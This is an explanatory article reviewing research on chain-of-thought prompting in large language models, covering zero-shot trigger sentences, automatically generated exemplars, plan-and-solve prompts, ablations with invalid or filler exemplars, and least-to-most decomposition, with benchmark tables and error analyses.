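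The second opening, "First,", isn't an instruction, but it scored within 1.4 points of the best sentence, a difference of about eight problems. A model trained to predict text is likely to continue "First," with the first step of a solution. The useful openings may therefore work mainly by making a worked solution the likely continuation, whether or not they tell the model to reason. Their meaning still matters, because adding "but reach an incorrect answer" to the best sentence lowered its score by 60 points. In Megan's problem, that version led the model to write that the candy would last 3 days, that this was incorrect, and that the correct answer was 4.

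Even the instructive openings score anywhere from 45.7% to 78.7%, so a user who tried only one or two could easily underestimate the model. The "step by step" instruction did best of those tried on MultiArith, so its score there may be slightly inflated.

### How the errors differ

The team read 50 of the wrong answers the model gave on MultiArith with the trigger sentence, and all 42 wrong answers it gave with eight exemplars.

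With the trigger sentence, the model sometimes continued past a correct answer. In one problem, Adam buys 13 tickets at 9 dollars each and has 4 left after riding the ferris wheel, and the model must find what the ride cost. It correctly calculated 9 × 9 = 81 dollars, then subtracted this from the 117 dollars he had spent on tickets and answered 36. At other times it never began to reason. When 12 people are waiting for the bumper cars, 10 leave and 15 join, the model restated these facts and concluded that 15 people were in line, but the correct answer is 17.

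Exemplars led the model to a different mistake, putting several operations into one line. For 2 country albums and 3 pop albums with 6 songs each, it wrote 2 × 6 + 3 × 6 = 24. With the trigger sentence, it calculated 12, then 18, then the correct total of 30. This fits the idea that one pass through the model can do only a limited amount of arithmetic, and it shows a drawback of copying a terse style.

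Calculation errors made up 26% of the failures with exemplars and 8% with the "step by step" instruction, but the instruction produced three times as many failures. Scaled to all 600 problems, these figures imply about ten calculation errors with each prompt. Unnecessary steps caused roughly 13 failures with the instruction and one with exemplars. Roughly 26 failures with the instruction and one with exemplars fell into a category that includes chains that never started, misread questions and chains that ran out of space. These rough estimates suggest that on such easy arithmetic, exemplars mainly help the model start properly and stop in time.

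### Was the ability already in the model?

Kojima and colleagues concluded that large models have a general capacity for multi-step reasoning and that "Let's think step by step" only elicits it. The instruction contains no method for dividing candy or tracking coins, so the method must come from training. It is much less clear what the model learned in training. It may have learned a general ability to reason in steps, or it may have learned to write worked solutions to familiar kinds of problems.

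Small models gained nothing from the instruction, so it can't elicit an ability that a model lacks. One small model, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, wrote "Step 1: Step 2: Step 3:" and so on up to 25, with nothing in between. Medium-sized models gained less from the instruction than from worked examples. Worked examples had tripled the 62-billion-parameter PaLM's GSM8K score to 29.9%, but the instruction raised its score only from 7.0% to 10.5%.

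Training beyond next-token prediction also made a large difference. The MultiArith scores of three large GPT-3 models show how much:

| Model | Question only | 8 standard exemplars | Trigger sentence | 8 chain-of-thought exemplars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original GPT-3 (175B) | 3.3 | 8.1 | 19.0 | 44.3 |
| text-davinci-001 | 8.0 | 14.0 | 47.8 | 36.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 17.7 | 33.7 | 78.7 | 93.0 |

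The sentence raised the original GPT-3's score almost sixfold, to 19.0%, although OpenAI had not fine-tuned that model to follow instructions. Instruction tuning therefore can't be the whole explanation. But 19.0% is still far below 78.7%. Exemplars more than doubled the original model's score again, so the sentence had left much of its ability unused. In text-davinci-001, which OpenAI had tuned, the sentence did better than the exemplars. Tuning may have taught the models to respond to such a sentence, improved their arithmetic, or both. These scores can't distinguish these effects, and the models may also differ in other ways.

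OpenAI did not publish the training data, so nobody outside the company could check it for worked solutions. Kojima's team replied that the gains appeared in several model families and on tasks other than arithmetic, which makes simple memorization unlikely. They also gave June 2021 as the end date for text-davinci-002's training data, some months before GSM8K came out. However, MultiArith dates from 2015, and a model can learn to write a certain kind of solution without memorizing any single example.

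Their second reply was that OpenAI's published description of its instruction data shows no special effort to teach multi-step reasoning. This is relevant only if the description applies to text-davinci-002. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) used the same model in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* and wrote that they were assuming it does, because OpenAI had not explicitly said so.

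Later work supports both sides. Kim, Joo and colleagues (2023), in *The CoT Collection*, fine-tuned two small models on written rationales that they made public. Average accuracy on a set of difficult tasks without exemplars rose by 4.3 points in the 3-billion-parameter model and by 2.6 points in the 11-billion-parameter model. Training on worked solutions can thus supply some of the ability, although these gains are far smaller than those Kojima's team attributed to a single sentence. Wang and Zhou, in *Chain of Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, instead studied models that were not prompted for steps. *Towards Interpretable and Inference-Optimal COT Reasoning with Sparse Autoencoder-Guided Generation* (2025) summarizes their work as suggesting that chains of thought are already present after initial training and appear when the software selects tokens differently.

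The evidence supports the word "elicits", but it doesn't establish that the elicited ability is general. The gap between prompted and unprompted reasoning soon narrowed. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT wrote out steps for arithmetic without any instruction, and that adding the "step by step" instruction no longer improved its arithmetic results. The original experiment can no longer be repeated because OpenAI has shut down the older GPT-3 models. A thread on its developer forum, *How to request the older models davinci-002 and babbage-002?*, gives the shutdown date as January 2024 and includes the error message that a request for text-davinci-002 now produces.

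### Exemplars that the model writes itself

Chains of thought produced with the "step by step" instruction can serve as exemplars. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) based their Auto-CoT method on this idea in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*.

"Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models" first tests a prompt built from the questions most similar to the test question, each solved by text-davinci-002 with "Let's think step by step". This scored 82.8% on MultiArith, while questions picked at random scored 86.2%. Similar questions did worse because the model tends to make the same mistake on all of them. One test question asks how long a chef will take to cook the rest of 15 potatoes if he has already cooked 8 and each takes 9 minutes. In the similar examples, the model had wrongly calculated the time for all the potatoes, so it repeated the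 mistake and answered 135 minutes. With random examples, it correctly answered 63.

Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation on the 128 MultiArith problems that the model had failed with the sentence alone. It still failed 46.9% of them when given similar exemplars, but only 25.8% when given random ones. On GSM8K and AQuA, where people had written correct solutions for the training questions, similar exemplars did slightly better than random ones, so similarity was harmful only when the solutions were unreliable.

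Auto-CoT chooses varied questions. A separate network turns each question into a list of numbers, with similar questions getting similar lists. A clustering algorithm then uses these lists to sort the questions into groups, usually eight. From each group, the method takes the question nearest the center that has at most 60 tokens and whose generated solution has at most five steps. These questions and their solutions become the exemplars. If the model gets one type of question wrong, the error should affect only one or two exemplars.

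With these exemplars, text-davinci-002 scored 92.0% on MultiArith and 47.9% on GSM8K, compared with 91.7% and 46.9% with Wei and colleagues' handwritten exemplars. Across ten datasets, Auto-CoT scored between 0 and 3.5 points higher. It had a slight advantage because every dataset got its own exemplars, while the same handwritten set was used for five of the six arithmetic datasets. On Codex, Auto-CoT scored lower on MultiArith (93.2% against 96.8%) but higher on GSM8K (62.8% against 59.4%).

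When used as exemplars, the model's own solutions, including some wrong ones, worked as well as human-written ones, and both beat the trigger sentence alone. The human-written exemplars therefore can't have been supplying a method the model lacked on these benchmarks. They more likely showed it what a complete solution to this type of question looks like. This is stronger evidence than the trigger sentence's results alone that the prompts elicit an ability the model already has.

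### Searching for a better sentence

Kojima's team had written their trigger sentences by hand. Zhou and colleagues automated the search with a program that has a language model propose instructions, scores each one and keeps the best. In general form, it looks for the instruction

ρ* = argmaxᵨ E[f(ρ, Q, A)],

where Q is a question, A is the desired output, f measures how well instruction ρ leads the model from Q to A, and E is the average over examples.

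The team collected solutions that the model had written after "Let's think step by step" and discarded those with wrong answers. They then searched for an opening, starting with "Let's", that made the remaining solutions as probable as possible. The best one they found starts with "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and adds that the purpose is to make sure the answer is right. With this opening, accuracy rose by 3.3 points on MultiArith, to 82.0%, and by 2.3 points on GSM8K, to 43.0%.

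The improvement is small, and the design of the search may be one reason. Its targets were solutions that the original sentence had already produced, so it rewarded openings that led to the same kind of text. It could not reward an opening for solving problems that the original sentence failed on.

### Asking for a plan

In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (2023), Wang, Xu and colleagues first tested "Let's think step by step" on 100 GSM8K problems with a newer model, text-davinci-003, and found 46 wrong answers. They attributed 7 to calculation errors, 12 to a missing step and 27 to a misunderstanding of the problem. Steps were especially likely to be missing when a problem needed many of them.

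Their replacement sentence is an instruction to understand the problem, devise a plan, and then carry it out step by step. A longer version, PS+, adds instructions to extract the relevant variables and their values, calculate intermediate results, and pay attention to the arithmetic. The team checked 100 outputs and found a plan in 90 of them.

| Prompt (text-davinci-003) | GSM8K | SVAMP | Average of six arithmetic datasets |
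| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Let's think step by step" | 56.4 | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 58.2 | 72.0 | 72.9 |
| PS+ | 59.3 | 75.7 | 76.7 |
| 8 chain-of-thought exemplars (4 for AQuA) | 58.4 | 80.3 | 77.6 |

A detailed instruction came close to matching exemplars on arithmetic. On CommonsenseQA it scored 71.9%, above the original sentence (65.2%) but below exemplars (78.3%). Part of the gain probably comes from selection, because Wang and colleagues tried several versions of the longer prompt on each dataset and reported the best. On AQuA, for example, the three versions they tried ranged from 42.9% to 46.0%. More detail did not always help. Asking the model to extract the variables first, without mentioning a plan, lowered the GSM8K score to 50.5%.

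The choice of model mattered more than the wording. With the original sentence, text-davinci-003 scored 15.7 points higher on GSM8K than text-davinci-002, and the best new prompt added another 2.9 points.

On the 100 problems from the error analysis, PS+ reduced missing steps from 12 to 7 and calculation errors from 7 to 5. The number of misunderstood problems stayed at 27.

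## Experiments that change what the examples say

A worked example contains equations, explanatory words, a familiar layout and extra text before the answer. To find out which of these produces the gain, researchers change only one feature of the examples and run the test again. The model needed that feature if accuracy falls to the level of standard prompting, but not if accuracy stays high. Changing only one feature is hard in practice, so several of the results are ambiguous.

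### Equations, dots and reasoning after the answer

Wei and colleagues tried three altered prompts. In one, each exemplar gives only an equation before its answer. In another, a row of dots takes the place of the steps, one dot for each character of the equation, so the model gets extra passes but writes nothing useful during them. In the last, the chain of thought comes after the answer. LaMDA 137B solved these percentages of the problems:

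| Exemplars contain | GSM8K | SVAMP | ASDiv | MAWPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only (standard prompting) | 6.5 | 29.5 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
| Chain of thought, then answer | 14.3 | 36.7 | 46.6 | 57.9 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 35.1 | 45.9 | 50.1 |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 28.0 | 39.4 | 41.3 |
| Answer, then chain of thought | 6.1 | 30.7 | 38.6 | 43.6 |

On GSM8K, none of the altered prompts kept any of the gain.

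The prompt with the reasoning after the answer is the most informative, because it contains the same worked solutions as the normal one. If those solutions helped only by reminding the model of relevant knowledge, this prompt should have raised accuracy too. It didn't, so the benefit must come from the steps the model writes before answering. The effect is even clearer on the last-letter task, where LaMDA correctly joined the last letters of two words 77.5% of the time when the reasoning came before the answer and never when it came after.

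Equations alone help on the easier benchmarks, preserving nearly all of the gain on ASDiv, most of it on SVAMP and about half on MAWPS. Many of these problems take only one or two steps, and the model can get the equation almost directly from the question. This is harder on GSM8K. In one of its problems, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong session and 25% more in the second 20 minutes. LaMDA, prompted for an equation, wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6. With a chain of thought, it calculated 4 × 1.25 = 5 for the second period and correctly gave a total of 9.

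Wei and colleagues concluded that such questions are too complicated to turn into an equation in one go. The model's equation, 4 + 20 × 0.25, does wrongly multiply minutes by a percentage, but it happens to equal 9, so the model would have got the right answer if it had calculated correctly. Equation-only exemplars remove the explanatory words and also make the model evaluate a whole expression in a single pass, and either change could explain the low GSM8K score.

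The result for dots suggests that extra passes through the model are not enough by themselves. However, LaMDA's training probably included nothing that would teach it to calculate while writing dots.

### Models that can use dots

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, to do this. Theirs was small, with 34 million parameters. Its main task was a puzzle called 3SUM. The input is a list of numbers such as 01, 10, 73 and 27, and the network has to determine whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit position, counting only the last digit of each sum. Here 10, 73 and 27 do, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10.

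Networks that had to answer immediately did poorly on longer lists, even with five times as many training steps. Networks given dots between the question and the answer reached 100% accuracy, and 94% on a second puzzle that involves matching pairs of disguised numbers.

Dots help with 3SUM because the work divides into independent parts that the network can do side by side. While processing one dot it can add 01 and 10, and while processing another it can add 01 and 73. A later layer then checks whether some third number completes any of the pairs. Dots don't help in the same way when each step needs the result of the one before, as in the cafeteria problem, because a dot puts no intermediate result into the text.

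The network also needed particular training data to learn to use the dots. Pfau and colleagues mixed the dotted examples with chains of thought that listed the sums of all the pairs, a method the network could carry out in parallel. When the chains were closer to ordinary reasoning, in which later steps depend on earlier results, the network did not learn to use the dots.

Commercial models of 2023 gained nothing from such filler, but some larger models now do, without any special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) report that filler raised the accuracy of the large model DeepSeek V3 on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%. Dots therefore failed in 2022 because the models of the time could not use them. Extra passes alone can help a strong model on some tasks.

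### Exemplars from another task

Kojima and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 arithmetic problems preceded by unaltered worked examples from CSQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense.

| Prompt | AQuA | MultiArith |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question only | 22.4 | 17.7 |
| Commonsense exemplars | 31.9 | 27.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 33.5 | 78.7 |
| Matched arithmetic exemplars | 39.0 | 88.2 |

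AQuA is multiple choice, like CSQA, whereas MultiArith requires a numerical answer. The commonsense exemplars produced more than half the gain of matched exemplars on AQuA, but only about an eighth on MultiArith. Kojima's team took this as support for the view that models use exemplars mostly to pick up a repeated format, and much less to work out the task.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The two gains are almost identical in percentage points (9.5 and 9.3), and the fractions differ mainly because there was much less to gain on AQuA. The commonsense chains are also short, and some do little more than restate the question and pick an option. A model that imitates them on MultiArith might skip the calculation, so the style of the reasoning could matter as much as the form of the answer. The exemplars did affect the model, since unsuitable ones left it 52 points behind the trigger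 sentence alone on MultiArith.

### Exemplars with wrong steps

If exemplars teach a model how to reason, exemplars with bad reasoning should make its reasoning worse. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) rewrote all eight arithmetic exemplars by hand so that the steps no longer made sense. In one problem, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The correct chain is 32 + 42 = 74 and 74 − 35 = 39. In the rewritten chain, the sister has 42 − 32 = 10 more than Leah, 10 + 35 = 45, and 45 − 6 = 39 are left, although there is no 6 in the problem. The arithmetic in all eight rewritten exemplars is correct, but it has little to do with the questions.

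Other tests used exemplars with the parts of the solution in scrambled order and exemplars with steps unrelated to the problem. The scores are for text-davinci-002 on 800 GSM8K problems.

| Exemplars contain | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Answer only (standard prompting) | 15.4 |
| Correct steps | 48.5 |
| Invalid steps | 39.5 |
| Numbers that don't come from the question | 27.5 |
| Numbers and wording in scrambled order | 23.1 |
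| Numbers and wording from unrelated problems | 11.0 |

Invalid steps preserved 24 of the 33 points gained, or 73%. The paper's figure of "over 80-90%" is higher because it compares total scores, which include the 15.4% that the model achieves with no steps. On Bamboogle, a set of questions that require combining several facts, invalid steps preserved 76% of the gain.

The model did not copy the invalid reasoning in the exemplars. When its answer was right, its own chain of thought was almost always sound, and its wrong answers contained the same types of error as when the exemplars were correct. Of the 196 GSM8K problems that it solved with only one of the two prompts, it solved 62 with the invalid exemplars.

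The model did copy the mismatch between question and reasoning. In the unrelated version, the steps after Leah's question calculate how many inches Patricia's hair has to grow. Given exemplars like this, the model wrote chains about the wrong subject in 15 of the 20 outputs the team read, often about cats and dogs or passengers on buses. That explains why this prompt scored below standard prompting.

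Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, did roughly the opposite: they kept the plan of each solution and made the arithmetic false. They worked mainly with PaLM 62B, which solved 10.1% of GSM8K problems with standard prompting and 27.4% with normal chains of thought. False equations such as 5 + 3 = 7 lowered the latter score only to 24.4%. They made several other changes to the same exemplars:

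| Change to the exemplars | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Decimals for whole numbers (5.5 toys) | 28.2 |
| Greek letters for numbers (α toys) | 25.7 |
| Unusual word order ("With 5 toys, Shawn started") | 23.2 |
| Words without equations | 21.5 |
| Steps about other people and objects than the question | 16.6 |
| Equations without words | 10.0 |

Equations without words didn't help the model, just as they hadn't helped LaMDA. One test question asks how many legs there are in a pet shop with 5 dogs, 2 cats and 10 birds. Prompted for equations only, the model wrote 5 + 2 + 10 = 17. With a normal chain of thought, it first wrote that dogs and cats have four legs each and birds have two, which is needed for the equation but missing from the question. It then reached the correct total of 48.

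Errors in the exemplars greatly reduced accuracy on Sports Understanding, where the normal chain compares the athlete's sport with the sport the action belongs to. When Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh replaced the correct sport with a wrong one, such as soccer instead of basketball, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 46.0%. Standard prompting scored 71.1%, and guessing would score about 50%.

### A procedure or a format?

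Both teams concluded that the exemplars do little to teach the model how to solve the problems. According to Wang and colleagues, the model already has the ability from training, and the exemplars mainly show it what form the output should take, with steps that are relevant to the question and in a sensible order. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh argue that the steps show the model "what" to write more than "how" to solve the task.

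Wang and colleagues nevertheless object to much of the other team's evidence. In most of those altered exemplars the reasoning is still correct, because the question changes along with the steps. For example, if Shawn has α toys in both the question and the steps, the solution is as valid as before. The false equations are real errors, but a reader could still learn the method from them because the plan is intact. The rewritten chocolate problem is a stricter test because it destroys the plan.

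Even so, the "format" view doesn't explain everything. Text-davinci-002 scored nine points lower with invalid steps, losing more than a quarter of the gain, so correct reasoning in the exemplars helped. The sports result is harder to reconcile with this view, because the model did much worse with false exemplars than with no reasoning.

A likely explanation is that the influence of the exemplars depends on how well the model already knows the task. Wang and colleagues found signs of this when they repeated their GSM8K test on other models:

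| Model | Answer only | Correct steps | Invalid steps | Unrelated steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaLM | 15.0 | 37.0 | 31.8 | 16.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | 15.4 | 48.5 | 39.5 | 11.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | 15.2 | 54.5 | 51.5 | 16.2 |
| Flan-PaLM | 21.8 | 63.8 | 64.4 | 64.5 |

Flan-PaLM is a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on chains of thought, including arithmetic ones. It did equally well with steps about chocolates and steps about hair, so it hardly used the exemplars' content. Grade-school arithmetic must have been familiar to all four models. The rule that a sentence is plausible if the athlete and the action belong to the same sport is more specialized, so a model may have to take the rule from the prompt, including any mistakes in it.

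Joining last letters and tracking a coin are less familiar tasks that would test this idea well, but Wang's team could not use them. Every step in a last-letter solution has the same wording and none depends on another, so there is nothing to scramble. Their conclusion is therefore well supported for familiar arithmetic and factual questions, but not for unfamiliar procedures.

They also point out a drawback of relying on earlier training. Someone could read the invalid exemplars as a request for invalid reasoning, in which case the model failed to follow the prompt. A model that relies on its training may likewise overlook an unusual but correct method in the exemplars, even when a user needs that method for a new kind of problem.

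### Exemplars with more steps

In *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022) varied the length of the exemplars' solutions while keeping them correct. For GSM8K, they compared the eight training problems whose solutions had the most steps with eight random training problems and with Wei's handwritten set. They counted each line as a step, so the handwritten exemplars average 3.4 steps even though none needs more than two operations.

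| Exemplars | Average steps | text-davinci-002 | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten | 3.4 | 48.1 | 61.0 |
| Random | 2.8 | 49.7 | 60.4 |
| Most steps | 9.0 | 55.4 | 66.6 |

Longer solutions also make the prompt longer, so the team tried to separate the two effects on 200 further problems. A prompt with eight exemplars of nine steps each scored 58.5%, while one with 24 exemplars of three steps each, also 72 steps in total, scored 51%. The gain therefore depends on having many steps within one solution.

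Two other comparisons complicate this. Eight exemplars chosen for length, with 50% more text but fewer steps, scored 57%. That is a difference of three problems, and these exemplars still averaged more than seven steps each, so the comparison barely separates the effect of length from that of the number of steps. With nine-step exemplars whose steps were about half as long, accuracy fell to 51%, so having many steps is not enough if each is too terse.

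Small details of the prompt had effects of a similar size. In the same tests, using the examples with the most steps raised accuracy by 5.5 points, and changing the label "Q:" to "Question:" raised it by another 4.

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh got a result that seems to conflict with this. With exemplars from the GSM8K training set whose solutions were shorter than Wei's, text-davinci-002 improved from 46.9% to 52.4%, but Codex fell from 65.6% to 62.5%. So text-davinci-002 did better with both longer and shorter exemplars than with the handwritten set. Both replacement sets came from GSM8K itself, which may have helped, although Fu and colleagues gained only 1.6 points on this model from random GSM8K exemplars. The advantage of long solutions is probably real, since it appeared in both models and on other datasets, but more steps are not always better.

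Fu and colleagues applied the same idea to self-consistency. They sampled 50 chains of thought for each question and took the majority answer from only those with the most steps, which raised text-davinci-002's accuracy on GSM8K from 71.5% to 72.6%.

The paper contradicts itself on which test problems benefit from longer exemplars, the important question for easy-to-hard generalization. According to its text, the gain is mainly on problems with few steps, and there is no clear difference on the hardest ones. But according to the caption of the accompanying chart, simple exemplars work better on GSM8K problems of up to three steps, and complex exemplars work better on longer ones. Exemplars work best when they are about as long as the problem if the caption is right, but long exemplars do little for long problems if the text is right.

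### How hard the test problems were

Few of these experiments used problems much harder than the exemplars. Many of the arithmetic problems take one or two steps, as the handwritten exemplars do. GSM8K problems take up to eight steps, but Fu's exemplars were about as long as the longest of them. When Wei and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots or moved it after the answer in the last-letter and coin-flip tasks, they tested on items of the same length as the exemplars.

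The best evidence on longer problems comes from Wang and colleagues, who sorted their GSM8K results by the number of steps each problem needs. Examples with invalid reasoning lowered accuracy by about the same amount on short and long problems, so within this range, correct reasoning in the examples mattered no more on the longer problems.

The results of these experiments can't be extended to problems of twenty or fifty steps. A model may write sensible steps because its training text was full of them, and still fail to carry an intermediate result correctly into later steps. The experiments therefore explain much more about why chain-of-thought prompting helps than about why it fails on harder problems.

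## Tests on inputs longer than the examples

Wei and colleagues tested length generalization on their two toy tasks, joining last letters and tracking a coin, using exemplars with two words or possible flips and test items with up to four. With few-shot chain-of-thought prompting, PaLM joined the letters correctly this often (in percent):

| Model | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
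| PaLM 62B | 85 | 59.6 | 13.4 |
| PaLM 540B | 99 | 94.8 | 63.0 |

With standard prompting, both models got almost every three- and four-word item wrong. Wei and colleagues concluded that chains of thought help large models achieve length generalization, and they clearly do compared with standard prompting. But accuracy still fell steeply as items got longer. Adding two words raised PaLM 540B's failure rate from about 1% to 37%. If every word carried the same small chance of error, its three-word score would imply about 93% accuracy at four words, 30 points more than it achieved. A larger model only delayed the fall, since PaLM 540B did about as well on four words as PaLM 62B did on three.

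Accuracy declines more gradually on the coin task. PaLM 62B scored 96.8% with two possible flips, 91.0% with three and 72.4% with four. Guessing scores about 50%, so the four-flip score is less than halfway from guessing to perfect.

Lists of four words are too short to tell whether accuracy levels off or keeps falling. Later in 2022, a team that included Wei and several of his co-authors extended the lists to 12 words and proposed a different prompt for them.

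### Reusing the previous answer

*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Denny Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) takes the name of its method from educational psychology, where it describes a graded series of prompts that help a student learn a skill. The method works in two stages. The model first splits the problem into parts in response to one prompt, then solves the parts in response to further prompts, each containing the earlier answers. Both stages use examples, and neither involves training.

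For the letter task, the team compared this with a chain-of-thought prompt that used the same two lists, "think, machine" and "think, machine, learning". Both prompts solve the first list in the same way, by finding "k" and "e" and joining them into "ke". They differ only in how they solve the second:

| | Chain-of-thought exemplar | Least-to-most exemplar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First two words | The last letter of "think" is "k". The last letter of "machine" is "e". | "think, machine" outputs "ke". |
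| Third word | The last letter of "learning" is "g". | The last letter of "learning" is "g". |
| Joining | "k", "e", "g" leads to "keg". | "ke", "g" leads to "keg". |

The chain-of-thought example starts from scratch and joins three letters at the end, while the least-to-most example takes "ke" from the previous answer and adds one letter. The two solved lists in the least-to-most example form a recursive procedure. The first is the base case, with two words, and the second shows how to extend the answer when a list grows by one word. In principle, this procedure works for a list of any length.

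For the list "worm, jackson, widow, car", the method works like this:

1. The decomposition prompt leads the model to write out the growing sublists "worm, jackson", then "worm, jackson, widow", then the full list.
2. The next prompt contains the solved exemplars and the first sublist. The model finds "m" and "n" and answers "mn".
3. A program adds this answer to the prompt, followed by the second sublist. The model starts from "mn", finds the "w" of "widow" and answers "mnw".
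4. The last prompt contains both earlier answers and the full list. The model adds the "r" of "car" to "mnw" and gets "mnwr", which is correct.

Chain-of-thought prompting takes one model call for a list of any length, while least-to-most prompting takes four calls for this list and 12 for a list of 12 words.

### Lists of up to twelve words

Denny Zhou and colleagues drew random words from the 10,000 most common in a collection of English books and made 500 lists of each length. With standard prompting, code-davinci-002, the Codex model, got every list wrong. With the other prompts, it got these percentages right:

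| Prompt | 4 words | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of thought, 2 exemplars | 84.2 | 69.2 | 50.2 | 39.8 | 31.8 |
| Chain of thought, 8 exemplars | 91.0 | 79.8 | 56.8 | 46.8 | 38.4 |
| Least-to-most, 2 exemplars | 94.0 | 88.4 | 83.0 | 76.4 | 74.0 |
| Least-to-most, 4 exemplars | 96.0 | 92.0 | 84.6 | 80.2 | 76.6 |

As lists grew from 4 to 12 words, accuracy fell by 52 percentage points with chain-of-thought prompting and by 20 with least-to-most prompting. Increasing the number of chain-of-thought examples to eight made the prompt more than four times as long as the least-to-most one, but raised accuracy on 12-word lists only from 31.8% to 38.4%. All eight examples used lists of two or three words, so they repeated the same short procedure without showing how to extend it.

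Least-to-most prompting slows the drop in accuracy as lists get longer, but it can't make up for a model that often fails on short lists. With this method, an older Codex model, code-davinci-001, solved only 19.6% of the four-word lists and 0.1% of the 12-word lists.

Most of the errors came from joining the letters. Given "pattern, vote, afterwards, solemn", the model correctly listed the letters n, e, s and n in its chain of thought, but joined them as "ness" instead of "nesn". "Ness" is a common English word ending, so the model may have written the more likely string. On a 12-word list, it found all the letters but left out an "e" when joining them.

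Least-to-most prompting makes each joining step smaller, but the model still has to copy the growing string every time. Denny Zhou's team read 20 of its failures on 12-word lists with the two-exemplar prompt and found joining errors in 19. The model dropped a letter in 12 of these and added one in 7. It got the last letter of a word wrong only once. In one failure on a shorter list, it had to add "w" to "dte" but answered "dte". The model split every list into subproblems correctly, up to the maximum of 12 words.

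These results don't show exactly why the method works. It replaces one long join with many short ones, but it also gives the model one subproblem per call and much more text to build on. A prompt that showed the recursive steps within a single chain of thought would separate these effects, but the team did not try one on this task.

### Longer commands

The second test was SCAN, a benchmark from 2018 in which a model translates simple commands into sequences of actions. For example, "look thrice after jump" becomes JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. The commands combine a few verbs with words such as "left", "around", "twice" and "after", so SCAN mainly tests compositional generalization. In its length split, the test commands need longer action sequences than any in the training set.

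Denny Zhou and colleagues did no training and used the same 14 translated commands in their chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompts. Least-to-most prompting also used a separate prompt with eight examples of how to break up a command. The method splits "look around right thrice and walk" into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk", and the model then translates the pieces in order. "Look right" is a right turn and a look, "around" repeats this pair four times, and "thrice" brings the total to 12 pairs. With the final walk, the answer has 25 actions.

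| Prompt | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard prompting | 16.7 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| Chain of thought | 16.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Least-to-most | 99.7 | 76.0 | 60.7 |

Chains of thought did not help here, although they showed how to translate each part of a command and combine the results. Both prompts contained the same translated commands, so the gain must come from splitting the command first and solving the pieces in order.

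The score of 99.7% is less surprising given how much help the team gave the model. They chose the 14 commands to cover the meaning of every SCAN expression, so the model never had to work out what an unfamiliar word meant. They also let it write repeated actions in a short form, such as "LOOK" * 2, which a program then expanded, so it could give a 25-action answer without writing 25 actions. However, the chain-of-thought prompt had both advantages and still failed on five of every six commands.

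With least-to-most prompting, code-davinci-002 failed on only 13 commands. In six, it miscalculated a repetition, for instance by writing that doing a set of four actions "thrice" gives 9 actions instead of 12. In the other seven, it treated "after" as "and", so it put the two parts in the wrong order.

Models trained on SCAN still do worse on longer outputs. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), accuracy on the length split generally declined when the correct answer was longer than 24 to 26 tokens. This happened both after fine-tuning on correct answers and after reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning gave higher scores. A hand-written decomposition can thus help a model produce longer SCAN outputs correctly, which training on short examples does not reliably achieve.

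### Word problems with more steps

A word problem doesn't come with an obvious way to split it. For GSM8K, Denny Zhou and colleagues used a single two-step exemplar. In it, Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and the question is how many they have together. The least-to-most version first lists two questions, how many apples Anna has and how many they have together, and then answers them with 2 + 5 = 7 and 5 + 7 = 12. The chain-of-thought version gives the same solution without listing the questions. With either version, the model produces the whole answer in one call.

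Codex solved these percentages of the problems, grouped by the number of steps in the expected solution:

| Prompt | All | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of thought | 60.9 | 76.7 | 67.3 | 59.4 | 39.1 |
| Least-to-most | 62.4 | 74.5 | 68.9 | 59.7 | 45.2 |

With one solved problem about apples, chain-of-thought prompting gave Codex an overall score only about two points below what it achieved with Wei's eight exemplars. The overall score does not show that performance fell by almost half between problems with two steps and those with five or more. Length is probably not the only cause, because longer GSM8K problems usually differ in structure too.

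Listing the questions first raised accuracy by six points on the longest problems and lowered it by two on the shortest. This effect is small compared with those on the letter task and SCAN. When the team wrote decompositions by hand for the problems that least-to-most prompting had failed, the model could solve almost all of them. So it could generally do the individual steps but had failed to find the right ones.

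Finding a useful subproblem is the hard part of a word problem. For a list of 12 words, the first 11 always make a useful subproblem, and anyone can see this without solving anything. In the earlier problem about Marissa's 12-mile trail, the useful subproblem is to find how much time she has left, but the text doesn't mention this quantity. Someone who knows to look for it has already solved most of the problem. Denny Zhou's team similarly says that people have in effect solved a problem once they know how to break it up. Codex's success with hand-written decompositions therefore doesn't mean it was close to solving these problems by itself.

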